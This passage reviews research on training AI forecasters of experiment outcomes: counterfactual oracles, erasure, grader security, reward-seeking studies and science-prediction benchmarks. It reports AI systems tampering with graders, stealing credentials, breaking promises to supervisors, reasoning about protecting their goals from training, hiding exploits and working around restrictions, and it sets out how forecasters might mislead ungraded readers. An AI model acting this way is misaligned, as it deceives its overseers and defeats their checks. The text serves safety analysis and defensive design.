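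Christiano has the machine consult a real person when the coin lands heads because this gives it a concrete event to predict. He allows that a stronger predictor might manage with a hypothetical question. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes such a question, which asks for a probability as if someone were going to delete the answer immediately, though no one has to. Actually erasing answers takes more work, but it gives the predictor real cases to learn from. If the hypothetical situation contradicts the training data, the probability is undefined, and almost any answer could pass as correct.

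In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano connects the idea to ordinary machine learning. Developers usually collect labelled examples, train a system on them and then release it, but over time the examples may stop resembling the questions people ask. Christiano proposes to keep training the system on a random sample of the real questions, drawn only after it has answered them. If the system can't predict the draw, it can't give better answers only to the questions that will be graded. The graded answers are then a fair sample of all its answers, though a small sample can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one answer in a thousand, fifty graded forecasts have only about a 5% chance of including it. Christiano expects the full procedure to be overkill in most cases, and regards it mainly as a check that a robust solution exists.

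Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, says that an erasure is the selection of an episode for training. In supervised learning, a program compares each answer with a label, which is the correct answer supplied by someone or something else. In his version, the oracle's answer must not influence the label, so it stays in a protected system until grading, though the people who produce the label may see the question. For an experiment, the label is the measured result, so the people running it may know which recipe they are testing but not what the forecaster expects. Wei Dai first wrote that this arrangement made cheating on the score impossible, but later changed his mind.

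A commenter on the post noticed that separate oracles can make each other's erasures ineffective. Suppose two firms publish forecasts for the twentieth company, each erases 5% of its own at random, and investors follow whichever forecast they can see. When one firm erases its forecast, the other's is usually still public. Each oracle then learns to predict profits that the other has raised, and if both keep learning, their forecasts settle at about 10, close to the self-confirming 10.5. If the firms shared the random draw, so that both erased together, the forecasts would return to 6.

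### Never read, usually read, always read

People can train a forecaster without reading any of its forecasts before grading, by reading every forecast except those that are erased, or by reading and grading every one. With 1,000 forecasts and a 5% chance that each is erased, people would read none before grading under the first method, about 950 under the second, and all 1,000 under the third.

| Arrangement | Forecasts people can use in time | Forecasts scored | Best-scoring answer for the twentieth company |
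|---|---|---|---|
| Never read before scoring | 0 | 1,000 | 6 |
| Read except on erasure | about 950 | about 50 | 6 |
| Always read | 1,000 | up to 1,000 | 10.5 |

Turtel and colleagues never let a forecast reach anyone who could affect the result. The events had already happened, the model received only information from before a cutoff date, and the system that determined the outcomes didn't see the forecasts. This makes the random draw unnecessary and lets every forecast be used as training data. The forum comment *Can't we avoid this just by being careful about credit assignment?* states the rule simply: people shouldn't look at predictions they will train on until those predictions have resolved. Reading them afterward is harmless because the reader can no longer affect the score.

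Random erasure gives up most of the training data so that people can get timely advice. It makes most sense once the forecaster is good, when people want to use its forecasts but still notice if it gets worse. If people always read the forecasts, every experiment they run can be used for training, but the forecaster can earn reward by influencing its readers.

A developer can also train on unread forecasts and then let people read new ones without scoring them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a similar approach for a system they call Scientist AI. It learns from a fixed dataset and is never rewarded based on the effects of its published predictions. People can add any effects they later observe to the dataset for the next training run, as ordinary observations. The drawback for experiment forecasts is that researchers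 keep inventing new kinds of experiments. A forecaster that stopped learning last year may predict them poorly, and nobody would know without scoring its new forecasts.

### When a fixed program runs the experiment

The company oracle's forecasts had to be erased before anyone read them because readers changed the profits. A forecast doesn't affect a program that runs fixed code on fixed data, so it is very unlikely to cause the result it predicts.

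*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a forecast can't change the correct answer to a question that specifies everything through which the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half, and distancing always prevents them. Then no forecast of the number of cases can be right, because a high forecast leads to few cases and a low one to many. The forecaster can still correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it, because the forecast affects the number of cases only through the officials' decision.

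An experiment forecast already has this form, since it predicts the result of running particular code. If the forecast can affect the result only by affecting which code runs, then E(F | E) is the ordinary expected value of F, and it stays correct after people have read it. If the forecast also has a small influence in other ways, the resulting error is limited. For yes-or-no forecasts scored by squared error, a bound from Oesterheld and colleagues implies that if the true probability moves by at most 1% of any change in the forecast, the best-scoring forecast is off by at most half a percentage point.

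That prevents self-confirming predictions, but Armstrong and O'Rourke were also worried about persuasion. An answer might persuade a reader to change the grading file or release the oracle, and fixed training code doesn't prevent that. Sealing the forecast adds more protection when the forecaster writes more. A loss between 0.900 and 1.100, given to three decimal places, is one of only 201 possible answers and seems unlikely to persuade anyone to do anything, but several pages of reasoning might. In Turtel and colleagues' tests, the trained models wrote an average of between about 360 and 2,700 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, although only the final probability counted toward the reward. To get the protection of an unread answer, the developer has to seal the reasoning along with the number.

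### Where a forecast can still affect the result

People who read a forecast can change their behaviour in ways that make the forecaster look better than it is. In one experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026), 201 people played five rounds of a game in which they took either one box or two. The researchers told them that an AI had predicted their choice and that the prediction had already determined what one of the boxes contained. Each participant's prediction actually stayed the same in every round, but the predictions' accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because participants changed their behaviour. Part of this may have been ordinary learning, since people who kept finding a box empty had a good reason to take the other one too. But someone who saw only the accuracy would have thought the AI was improving. Erasure keeps this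 kind of improvement out of the reward, but it doesn't stop people from reacting to the forecasts they do read.

A forecast can influence research even when no person reads it. Lin and colleagues used forecasts as rewards, which affected the training recipes their model proposed next. They rescaled and capped the rewards to limit the damage from extreme forecasts. They also added proposals to the training pool with predicted gains in place of measured ones, so errors in the forecasts could enter the training data. A developer therefore has to hide a forecast from other programs as well as from people to keep it from influencing its own score.

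Even if the code for each experiment is fixed, a forecaster could still gain by steering its readers toward an experiment whose result is easy to predict, because only the chosen experiments produce scores. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules don't generally reward correct forecasts in this situation.

People who implement an experiment can influence its result without meaning to. A programmer who expects an improvement and sees a worse loss will probably look for a bug, while one who expected a worse loss may accept it. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) found that studies tend to report larger effects and more significant results when the experimenters aren't blind to which subjects received which treatment. Blind studies may also be more careful in other ways, so expectations may not explain the whole difference.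 In an experiment forecast, the code is final before the forecaster sees it, so the remaining precaution is simply to hide the forecast from anyone who later repairs the code.

Analysis leaves similar room for influence, including when AI agents do it. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned opposing beliefs often reached opposite conclusions from the same data. The agents in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) were told in advance which quantity to estimate, but their results still varied with the persona or the model. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), one agent judged a hypothesis supported in 2 of 20 runs under the default instructions, and in 18 of 20 when told to pick the defensible analysis that best matched the hypothesis.

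Seeing a forecast probably influences an agent's analysis less than being assigned a belief or told to find support, but there is still no reason to show the agent the forecast. The developer can store it where the agent can't open it until the agent has submitted its conclusion.

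## Whether unread scoring makes the forecaster safe

If nobody sees a forecast until a program has scored it, the forecaster can't raise its score by influencing a reader. The claim that this makes the forecaster safe to use depends on five premises.

1. The measured result does not depend on the forecast.
2. The forecaster cannot tamper with the grader.
3. Training produces a system that cares only about the current episode's score.
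4. That system cannot tell the answers a program will grade from the answers people will read.
5. The answers people read are as harmless as the graded ones.

"Cares" means that the system behaves as if it were pursuing a score, whatever happens inside it. Engineers can do a lot to make premises 1 and 2 true. Premise 3 is harder to ensure because it concerns what training produces, and a good score doesn't prove that the premise is true.

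### Repeated questions and several oracles

A program that runs fixed code on fixed data gets the same result whatever anyone forecast, so premise 1 seems to hold for a single forecast. But people ask many questions, often of more than one oracle. Rubi and Johannes, who studied how oracles might generalise from their training, expect people to repeat a question after its answer is erased, because they still want the answer. If they read the reply to the rephrased question and act on it, the oracle has influenced the result that will grade its hidden answer.

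Other oracles' forecasts can also influence the outcome when one oracle's forecast is erased, as with the two firms forecasting the twentieth company's profit. Even an oracle that predicts a world without itself has to account for the others, so Rubi and Johannes argue that with n oracles, each answer ends up n rounds into a loop of forecasts about forecasts. With ten oracles, the forecast for the twentieth company would be 10.45, almost the self-confirming 10.5. Predicting a world where oracles can't exist would solve the problem completely, but Rubi and Johannes know of no way to train an oracle to do that.

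When a question asks what loss a particular piece of code will reach in training, forecasts don't affect the loss, so ten oracles give the same answer as one. A program can also check the numerical answer to "What is the lowest loss our laboratory will reach by March?", but the forecasts people read before March will affect which changes they try. A developer who wants premise 1 to hold has to keep questions like this out of the forecaster's training.

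### The grader is a physical system

Wei Dai originally argued, in a post on counterfactual oracles, that a program which only measures the distance between an answer and a label is too simple to hack. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that the program runs on a physical computer, and that the oracle's output can affect physical things. Making the grader very hard to hack is then the old problem of containing a dangerous system, because the developer is still running something that searches for ways to cause harm and hoping that the containment works.

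Wei Dai asked whether much risk remained if a memory buffer held the answer and the label came from elsewhere, but then found a harder problem. Training might produce a system that minimises the real distance between its answer and the result, or one that minimises whatever number the grading computer reports. The two behave identically until they have a chance to tamper, so their scores don't distinguish them. Even a system that minimises the real distance could do so by changing the result. The developer needs a system that ignores any influence it has over the result, which Wei Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

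Some models tamper when they can. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Anthropic model on 80 environments in which they knew it could cheat. The trained model was willing to alter its own reward function, and in one simulated security test it stole credentials and tried to hijack the grader. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

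That model could run commands, however, which an experiment forecaster doesn't need to do. If the grading program accepts only the 201 three-decimal losses between 0.900 and 1.100, each answer carries less than eight bits of information. A thousand forecasts together carry less than a kilobyte, and each number chosen to attack the grader instead of to be accurate is likely to lower the forecaster's score. The answer to an open question such as "How should we make this model safer?" may run to thousands of words, which can sway the person or language model grading it.

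Turner's objection still applies to everything the forecaster can do before it answers. If it can use the internet or run programs on the grader's machine while it reasons, keeping its answer short no longer gives much protection.

### When another AI controls the outcome

An oracle could also go wrong without attacking anything. Wei Dai worried that it might predict a future in which a hostile agent, such as another AI system, has taken over its training signal. The best-scoring answer would then be whatever that agent chose to reward, so people today would read an answer that served the agent. In a stranger version, the oracle concludes that it is in a simulation and that whoever runs it will change the signal.

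With a numerical answer and squared error, it is possible to work out how much this matters. Let q be the probability that the forecaster gives to a takeover, m the result it otherwise expects, and h the result the hostile agent would report. Its best forecast is

(1 − q)m + qh.

If all results must lie in a range 0.2 wide and q is one in a thousand, the forecast moves by at most 0.0002, far less than the difference between two runs of the same code. This limit assumes that the hostile agent controls the measurement but not the scoring formula. If the agent could award any score, a large enough score would outweigh even a tiny q.

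A short experiment makes q smaller because the takeover has to happen before the program computes the score. That leaves about five minutes in an autoresearch run, but three months when the forecast is of a share price that far ahead.

### Goals that reach past the episode

A system that aimed for high scores over many episodes might score badly in one episode to make later questions easier. In a comment on Wei Dai's post, Ofer described a training algorithm that could produce such a system even though it checks only one episode at a time. The algorithm randomises all the model's parameters if it fails an episode and leaves them unchanged if it succeeds, so in the long run the model that remains is one that keeps succeeding. A model with a 90% chance of success per episode has about one chance in 38,000 of surviving 100 episodes. A model that raises its chance to 99.9%, perhaps by influencing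 which questions come next, has about nine chances in ten.

Wei Dai pointed out that gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, adjusts the parameters in a direction that would have improved the current episode's score, so it should move away from parameters that lower that score to raise later ones. Ofer agreed, though he thought his own argument might still apply to evolutionary algorithms. Christiano said that most algorithms in common use are known to converge, at least roughly, to the best reward per episode, but that he saw no mechanical way to test whether an algorithm does.

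Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, accepted that standard training doesn't reward looking beyond the episode, but thought that systems which do so might be simpler, or easier for training to find. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards within an episode by a fixed factor per step. A system whose actions today can affect tomorrow's episode might naturally keep applying that discount past the end of the episode, instead of giving later rewards no weight. Wei Dai replied that a forecaster which gives one answer per episode has no later steps to discount, so gradient descent should keep shortening its horizon.

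A developer could bring back Ofer's problem by accident. Someone who trains ten forecasters with gradient descent and keeps the one with the best record over a year is selecting for success across episodes. Population-based training does this kind of selection deliberately, and Hubinger gave it as a case where the developer has directly rewarded looking ahead.

An experiment forecaster gains little from planning beyond its current forecast as long as someone else picks the experiments, because that forecast can't make later experiments more predictable. Rubi and Johannes also think that a forecaster may by default consider only the current episode when its forecasts affect neither later questions nor their results, but they don't know how to guarantee this.

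Even an oracle that cares only about the current episode may not be entirely safe. Ofer imagined one that causes many "luckier" copies of itself to run, each nearly certain to get a perfect score, so that it might itself be one of them. Training would penalise this if it happened in a training episode, and an oracle would need to output much more than three decimal places to do it.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

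Experiments on current models have measured a related tendency called reward-seeking, in which a model does what it believes its grader will reward. This is hard to detect when the grader rewards what users want, because a model that serves its grader then behaves the same way as one that serves its users. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore taught models that the grader rewards something different from what users want.

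They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers a certain coding style, f, and a different authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, that prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The measure is

R(grader prefers f) − R(grader prefers the opposite),

where R is the share of the model's programs written in style f. If the result is positive, the model sides with the grader. The documents never showed a model following anyone's preference, so the models had nothing to imitate.

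Højmark and colleagues applied this to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour grew over the run, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities changed much less. They then tested something more serious than coding style, a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could finish the work only by breaking that promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finished work, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

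The trend comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and may not generalize. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.

The o3 result is not direct evidence against premise 3. An experiment forecaster's grader rewards honest forecasts, so a forecaster that optimizes only for its grader's approval is close to what the premise requires. But Højmark and colleagues' definition also covers a model that earns high scores to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining. Such a model has a goal that extends well beyond the episode, and it would forecast just as accurately while a program was grading it.

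Other evidence on that distinction is mixed. Qi and colleagues found no sign that their reward-hacking model sought reward beyond the current episode, and it appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader. But in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) noticed GLM-5.3 reasoning about how training on its present actions would affect its later behaviour. They hadn't tried to elicit this, and the environments didn't mention training. In their examples, the model appeared to be protecting goals that it thought its developers shared, but a model could use the same reasoning to protect goals its developers would reject. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that wanting reward on the current episode is one of several similar motives, that some of the others are at least as plausible, and that their risks differ.

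### Why traits spread, and what that implies for a forecaster

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They checked it on several reinforcement-learning set-ups. A closely related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level is

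Δs̄ = Cov(w, s) / w̄,

where s is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for an answer without it, w is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability, and a bar marks an average.

Suppose half of a forecaster's answers include reasoning about the grader, and those answers score better, so each update multiplies their odds by 1.1. Their share rises to 52.4% after one update and 87% after twenty. This can happen even if the reasoning doesn't cause the better scores. In one artificial example in *Trait Hitchhiking*, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a trait that tended to accompany quality also became more common.

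Reasoning about the grader might help a forecaster in a harmless way. A model that works out that it is scored on squared error will report a mean rather than a median, and score better. But the same kind of reasoning may carry over to tasks where a high score depends on something other than accurate prediction.

Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. This is mildly reassuring about a system that only forecasts validation losses under one scoring rule, because habits specific to training runs should work as well for it as a general interest in reward.

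Neither the framework nor the o3 experiment tested such a system, though, and a developer would probably start with a general model that has already been through varied reinforcement learning rather than build one from scratch. Further training on forecasts might not change that model's existing motives, since a model that seeks reward for its own purposes can still forecast well.

### Predictors without a reward

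Bengio and colleagues propose avoiding training on reward altogether in their Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 version of the proposal, combines a world model that produces theories to explain the data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system is meant to understand the world without having any goals in it. People could use it to estimate how likely another AI system's planned action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high.

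An experiment forecaster is a much more modest project than the Scientist AI. It needs only questions, results and a scoring rule, all of which exist today, and experiments can check its answers within hours. The Scientist AI would have to answer many questions that no quick experiment can settle, including whether an action would be harmful. But its design is meant to rule out the goals that premise 3 only assumes are absent.

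In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger and colleagues ask what would happen if a language model were simply a good predictor of text and other observations. A user who wanted a brilliant paper on AI alignment would describe a situation in which such a paper exists, and the model would predict its contents. But the most likely author of such a paper may be another AI system, possibly a malign one. An accurate predictor would then reproduce that system's writing, including anything designed to manipulate the reader. They suggest describing situations where a human author is more likely.

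A forecaster that predicts a validation loss has no author to imitate, because the loss is measured rather than written. Imitation becomes a problem if the forecaster is asked to predict what a report on the run will contain, particularly in a laboratory where AI systems write the reports.

### Telling graded answers from read ones

Random erasure seems to settle premise 4, since the draw comes after the answer, provided the laboratory runs every experiment the draw selects. Some experiments are too expensive, and a laboratory whose draw selects a month-long run will be tempted to skip it. If it always skips such runs, the forecaster can infer from an experiment's size whether the answer will count, and forecasts of the largest runs go ungraded. The laboratory has to either pay for every experiment selected or treat its forecasts of large runs as untested.

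If a developer trains a forecaster on sealed forecasts and then releases it, the model has more clues about whether it is still being trained. The dates in a prompt or an unfamiliar optimiser in the code may be enough to show that training is over. Models can also respond to grading without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had referred to one.

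Even perfect uncertainty wouldn't deter a system that already had other goals. Suppose it gains g by misleading a reader and loses c if a program grades the misleading answer instead. With a grading probability of p, misleading people pays on average when

(1 − p)g > pc.

At p = 5%, honesty has the higher expected payoff only if c is more than 19 times g. But the graded answers are a fair sample, so training discourages misleading answers if they are inaccurate.

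### Errors too small for the score

A fair sample doesn't establish premise 5, because the score measures accuracy, and accurate answers can still harm people. For example, it is dangerous to publish a correct forecast that some change would make a model far better at designing pathogens, and erasing 5% of such forecasts won't help.

A forecaster could also influence its readers more subtly, by starting from its honest estimate and shading the number. Rubi and Johannes point out that an oracle can predict a world where nobody reads its answer and still know that people in the real world will. They compare this to someone answering whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may pick the answer their real friends will like best.

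The scoring rule penalizes large distortions heavily but small ones very little. Moving a forecast by δ away from the honest value adds δ² to the expected squared error. A shift of 0.001 bits per byte therefore adds 0.000001, while the noise in a gain measured with one run of each recipe adds about 0.00005. If that noise is independent across measurements, the average error over fifty graded forecasts has a standard error of 0.001, and detecting a steady bias of 0.001 at two standard errors would take about 200 forecasts. When sixteen proposed changes have similar predicted gains, a bias that small could determine which three the laboratory runs.

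It isn't clear what a forecaster would achieve by choosing among nearly equal recipes, since that gives it little control over anything. Slanting the answer to an open question seems much more worrying, because a few altered sentences in a long research plan could change what people build, and squared error wouldn't detect the change.

### Experiment code as a second output

So far the forecaster has only output a number, but in autoresearch an AI agent also writes training code that a computer executes. A number can't do much unless it influences someone, while the code might read the stored forecast, alter the evaluation or connect to the internet as soon as it runs.

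If the same system writes the code and the forecast, premise 1 fails. The system can predict a loss of 0.995 and write a program that stops training when the loss reaches 0.995. Its forecast is almost perfect, although it has learned nothing about how training works. A proper scoring rule can't prevent this, because it rewards honest beliefs about a result the forecaster doesn't control.

Premise 2 may also be false, even if a different AI system writes the code. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

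Developers may not know which experiments can reach the internet. In a separate review of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that its first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, one of which contained another incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

A developer can restore premise 1 by having a person or another system write the code and showing the forecaster only the final version. The reward for the code's writer must not depend on the forecast's accuracy, or the writer will also have a reason to make results predictable.

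To protect the grader, the code should run on a machine with no network connection, no passwords and no copy of the forecast, and a different machine should evaluate the trained model. Some file formats for saved models can contain executable code, so the evaluating machine should accept only the numerical weights and load them into a human-written program.

A stricter option is to have the AI system choose settings from a menu instead of writing code. With ten settings and eight options for each, it could still specify about a billion recipes, but its full selection would carry only 30 bits. People would write and check the code once. However, the system could never propose an optimiser or an architecture that wasn't on the menu.

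## Predicting results in neuroscience and other sciences

A forecaster with no reason to mislead anyone is useful only if its forecasts are accurate. Outside machine learning, most of the evidence on accuracy comes from tests in which a model tries to identify or state the hidden result of a completed study. Scores range from 81% in neuroscience to about 25% across physics, chemistry and biology, and much of the gap comes from differences in how the questions are posed.

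### Two versions of an abstract

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, an early test of this kind. For each of 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023, neuroscientists wrote a second version that changed the result but kept the background and methods. They might swap the roles of two brain regions or change "decreases" to "increases", then edit any later words that would reveal the change. The test-taker sees both versions and picks the real one, so guessing scores 50%.

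The models never answer in words. A program measures how surprising each version is to the model and counts the less surprising one as its choice. The measure is called perplexity. For a text of t tokens,

PPL = exp(−(1/t) Σ log p_i),

where p_i is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. A model that gave every token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. Tiny differences can settle the choice. Suppose two versions of 250 tokens differ in one word, the model gives the real word a probability of 0.3 and the substitute 0.1, and everything else is equally likely in both. The perplexities then differ by only 0.4%, but the program still counts the real version as the model's pick.

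The 15 models averaged 81.4%. The 171 human participants, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, averaged 63.4%. The human average rose to 66.2% when counting only the fifth of answers with the highest self-rated expertise on the abstract being judged. The models scored higher than the participants in all five subfields.

The experts' score may be fairly easy to beat, though. Each expert judged a few randomly chosen abstracts from across neuroscience, and few people know the whole field well. A GPT-2 model with only 124 million parameters, trained only on neuroscience papers, also reached 63%.

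A model could do well by remembering the real abstracts, so Luo and colleagues checked for memorization in several ways. One method compares a text's perplexity with how well an ordinary compression program shrinks it. The model has probably memorized a passage if it compresses badly but has low perplexity. The Gettysburg Address shows this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts don't. This is weak evidence, because in models with known training data, the method gave similar results for scientific articles inside and outside the training set. As a stronger check, Luo and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch on data that ended in 2022 and contained no preprints and none of the test abstracts. The largest of these models, with 774 million parameters, still scored 72%.

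The models' accuracy fell sharply when they saw only the edited sentences, and it also fell when the rest of the abstract came from other papers in the same subfield. So the models were using the description of the particular study, not just noticing that the edited sentences read oddly.

The wider the gap between the two perplexities, the more often the models were right. The experts' confidence ratings tracked their accuracy too. Luo and colleagues call this calibration, but the gap by itself only ranks answers from less to more reliable. A forecaster graded with a proper scoring rule also has to know whether a gap of a given size means a 70% or a 90% chance of being right. Luo and colleagues did fit curves relating the gap to the chance of a correct answer, and these could supply the probabilities if they held for new questions.

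Further training on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers raised one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by three points, to the 86% reported in Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*. This training scored the model on predicting the next token, not on forecasting results, so the gain is a poor guide to what training on experimental outcomes could achieve.

### Whether picking the real abstract is forecasting

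On BrainBench, a model compares two finished abstracts, one of which always has the right result. Someone planning an experiment doesn't have such a pair to choose from. Silencing a brain region might have no detectable effect, or affect only half the animals, and a model that only has to compare "increases" with "decreases" never needs to consider either possibility.

Authors write an abstract after they know the result, so traces of the result can also remain outside the edited sentences. For example, an opening line that describes a region's role in memory as poorly understood hints that the study found such a role. This line stays the same when the finding is edited, so a model could detect the mismatch with little information about the brain. The test of context can't distinguish detecting such a mismatch from real scientific inference, because both depend on the rest of the abstract.

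Luo and colleagues suggest that later systems could build on the two-way choice by generating a set of possible results for a study and judging how likely each one is. That would be much closer to forecasting an experiment. They also suspect that prediction in neuroscience depends on many noisy, intertwined signals, in which case step-by-step reasoning wouldn't help much.

In a follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on the same neuroscience papers with every character in reverse order, then tested them on reversed BrainBench abstracts. These models scored slightly higher than models trained on normal text, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The reversed text was harder for them to predict overall, but they could still tell real abstracts from altered ones. Luo, Ramscar and Love conclude that language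 models are general pattern learners, and that success on a language task is no evidence that they process language as people do.

A model that reads backward usually meets the result before the method. It can still do well because the probability of a whole text is the same from either end:

p(method) × p(result | method) = p(result) × p(method | result).

A forward model estimates the left side and a backward model estimates the right. BrainBench compares whole abstracts, so both models measure how well the method and the result fit together. Forecasting an experiment requires only the second factor on the left, the probability of the result given the method. A model that does well on BrainBench may also estimate that probability well, but its score doesn't measure this separately.

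The score also includes text that comes after the result, which no forecaster would have. Luo and colleagues followed the models' preferences word by word and found that in 20% of abstracts, the model favored the wrong version at the first altered words but the right one by the end. It would be easy to run a stricter test that stops scoring at the end of the altered result, or one that hides both results and asks for a number.

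Some tests do hide the results. In PreScience, a benchmark from the research institute Ai2, a model predicts a paper's abstract, and a second language model rates how closely the prediction matches the real abstract on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-5 averaged about 5.6. The model has no answer options to help it, but its grade depends on how the second model rates similarity, and two abstracts can share most of their vocabulary while reporting opposite findings.

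### Four hundred and five new experiments

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave models a task closer to forecasting. Experts chose experiments from papers published after March 31, 2025, a date later than the training data of the models to be tested, and the models had no web access. The experts described each set-up and its measurements separately from the outcome, which should remove some of the hints in an abstract. Half of the 405 tasks are in biology, and the rest are split between physics and chemistry.

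About 40% of the tasks are multiple-choice questions with three or four options. Another 28% ask for a number, and a program marks it correct if it falls within a range the experts set beforehand. The remaining 32% ask for an answer in words, which a language model grades against a rubric. A program can therefore grade about two thirds of the tasks without a language model.

The models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts working in their own subfields scored about 20%. Background facts chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three points on average, but background the models wrote themselves usually lowered it, often by introducing irrelevant or misleading assumptions.

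Preparing the tasks took 7,380 hours of expert work and cost $336,000, or about $830 per task. A typical training run in Wang and colleagues' collection cost $127, so carefully preparing a question about a published experiment can cost more than running a new one in software.

### Knowing which predictions to trust

Sehwag and colleagues asked the experts and models to rate, with each answer, how predictable the outcome was without running the experiment, on a scale from 1 to 5. Experts were right about 5% of the time when they gave the lowest rating and about 80% of the time when they gave the highest. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their ratings of their own confidence were no better at indicating which answers were right.

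The experts can't have been very sure often. Their overall accuracy was 20%, so at most about a fifth of their answers can have been in the group that was 80% correct. Knowing which fifth is still useful. Suppose, to simplify, that a fifth of an expert's answers are 80% likely to be right, the rest are 5% likely, and the expert reports those probabilities. The expert's average squared error is then 0.07. A model that is also right 20% of the time has an error of 0.16 if it always assigns its answers a probability of 20%, and 0.65 if it always assigns them 90%.

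Training with a proper scoring rule should quickly teach the overconfident model to predict 20%. Getting from 0.16 toward 0.07 is harder, because the model has to learn which experiments are predictable. It may be able to, since the models in SciPredict were more accurate on the tasks that experts rated as predictable, although the models' own ratings did not reflect this difference. Until models can recognise predictable experiments themselves, a laboratory could ask an expert which of a model's forecasts to rely on.

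In BrainBench, by contrast, the models' confidence did track their accuracy. Luo and colleagues computed confidence from the model's internal probabilities, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the model to state it, partly because many commercial models don't give access to those probabilities. The probabilities may contain useful information about a model's reliability that its stated ratings leave out, which could explain the different results. The tasks also differ, though, and running both measures on the same questions would show whether the choice of measure matters.

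A model can make the same wrong prediction repeatedly, so its consistency isn't a safe substitute for confidence. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used language models to predict the conclusions of field experiments, which test people in ordinary settings instead of a laboratory. Their method was almost always right on 71% of the conclusions and almost always wrong on another 18%. Asking again and taking the majority answer wouldn't correct the predictions for that 18%, and a researcher who treated agreement as a sign of reliability would trust them.

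### From 81% to 25%

Scores on the two benchmarks differ partly because guessing scores higher on BrainBench. Guessing there scores 50%, while on SciPredict, someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions and got everything else wrong would score about 10 to 13%, assuming one correct option per question. The gap is still large on a scale where guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 100. On that scale, BrainBench's models average about 63 and its experts 27, while the best model on SciPredict scores about 15.

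Seeing the answer options also helps. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from multiple-choice questions and asked for written answers about the same experiments, accuracy fell for nearly every model. Numerical questions were generally the hardest. Giving a number requires working out both the direction of an effect and its size, while a choice between two results can be made by rejecting the less plausible one.

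Numerical forecasts are also graded severely. If the experts accept a reaction yield between 60% and 70%, forecasts of 72% and 5% count as equally wrong, although the first could be very useful to a chemist. A score based on distance from the measured value would give credit for near misses. It would also reward a forecaster in training for moving from 5% to 40%, which pass-or-fail grading does not.

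Accuracy also varies by field. Experts got about 26% of the physics tasks right, 23% in biology and 9% in chemistry, and chemistry was also the hardest field for the models on average. BrainBench covers only neuroscience, which is one of SciPredict's 14 biology subfields. Even within neuroscience, some results can be much easier to predict than others. Decades of earlier work may make it possible to predict whether silencing a group of cells impairs memory, but the exact size of the impairment may depend on details that no paper mentions.

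These scores are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do. In April 2026, Scale AI's *SciPredict* leaderboard still listed only the 15 models from the paper, none newer than December 2025, with Gemini 3 Pro first at 25.3%. Newer models are harder to test because their training data may include the papers the questions come from.

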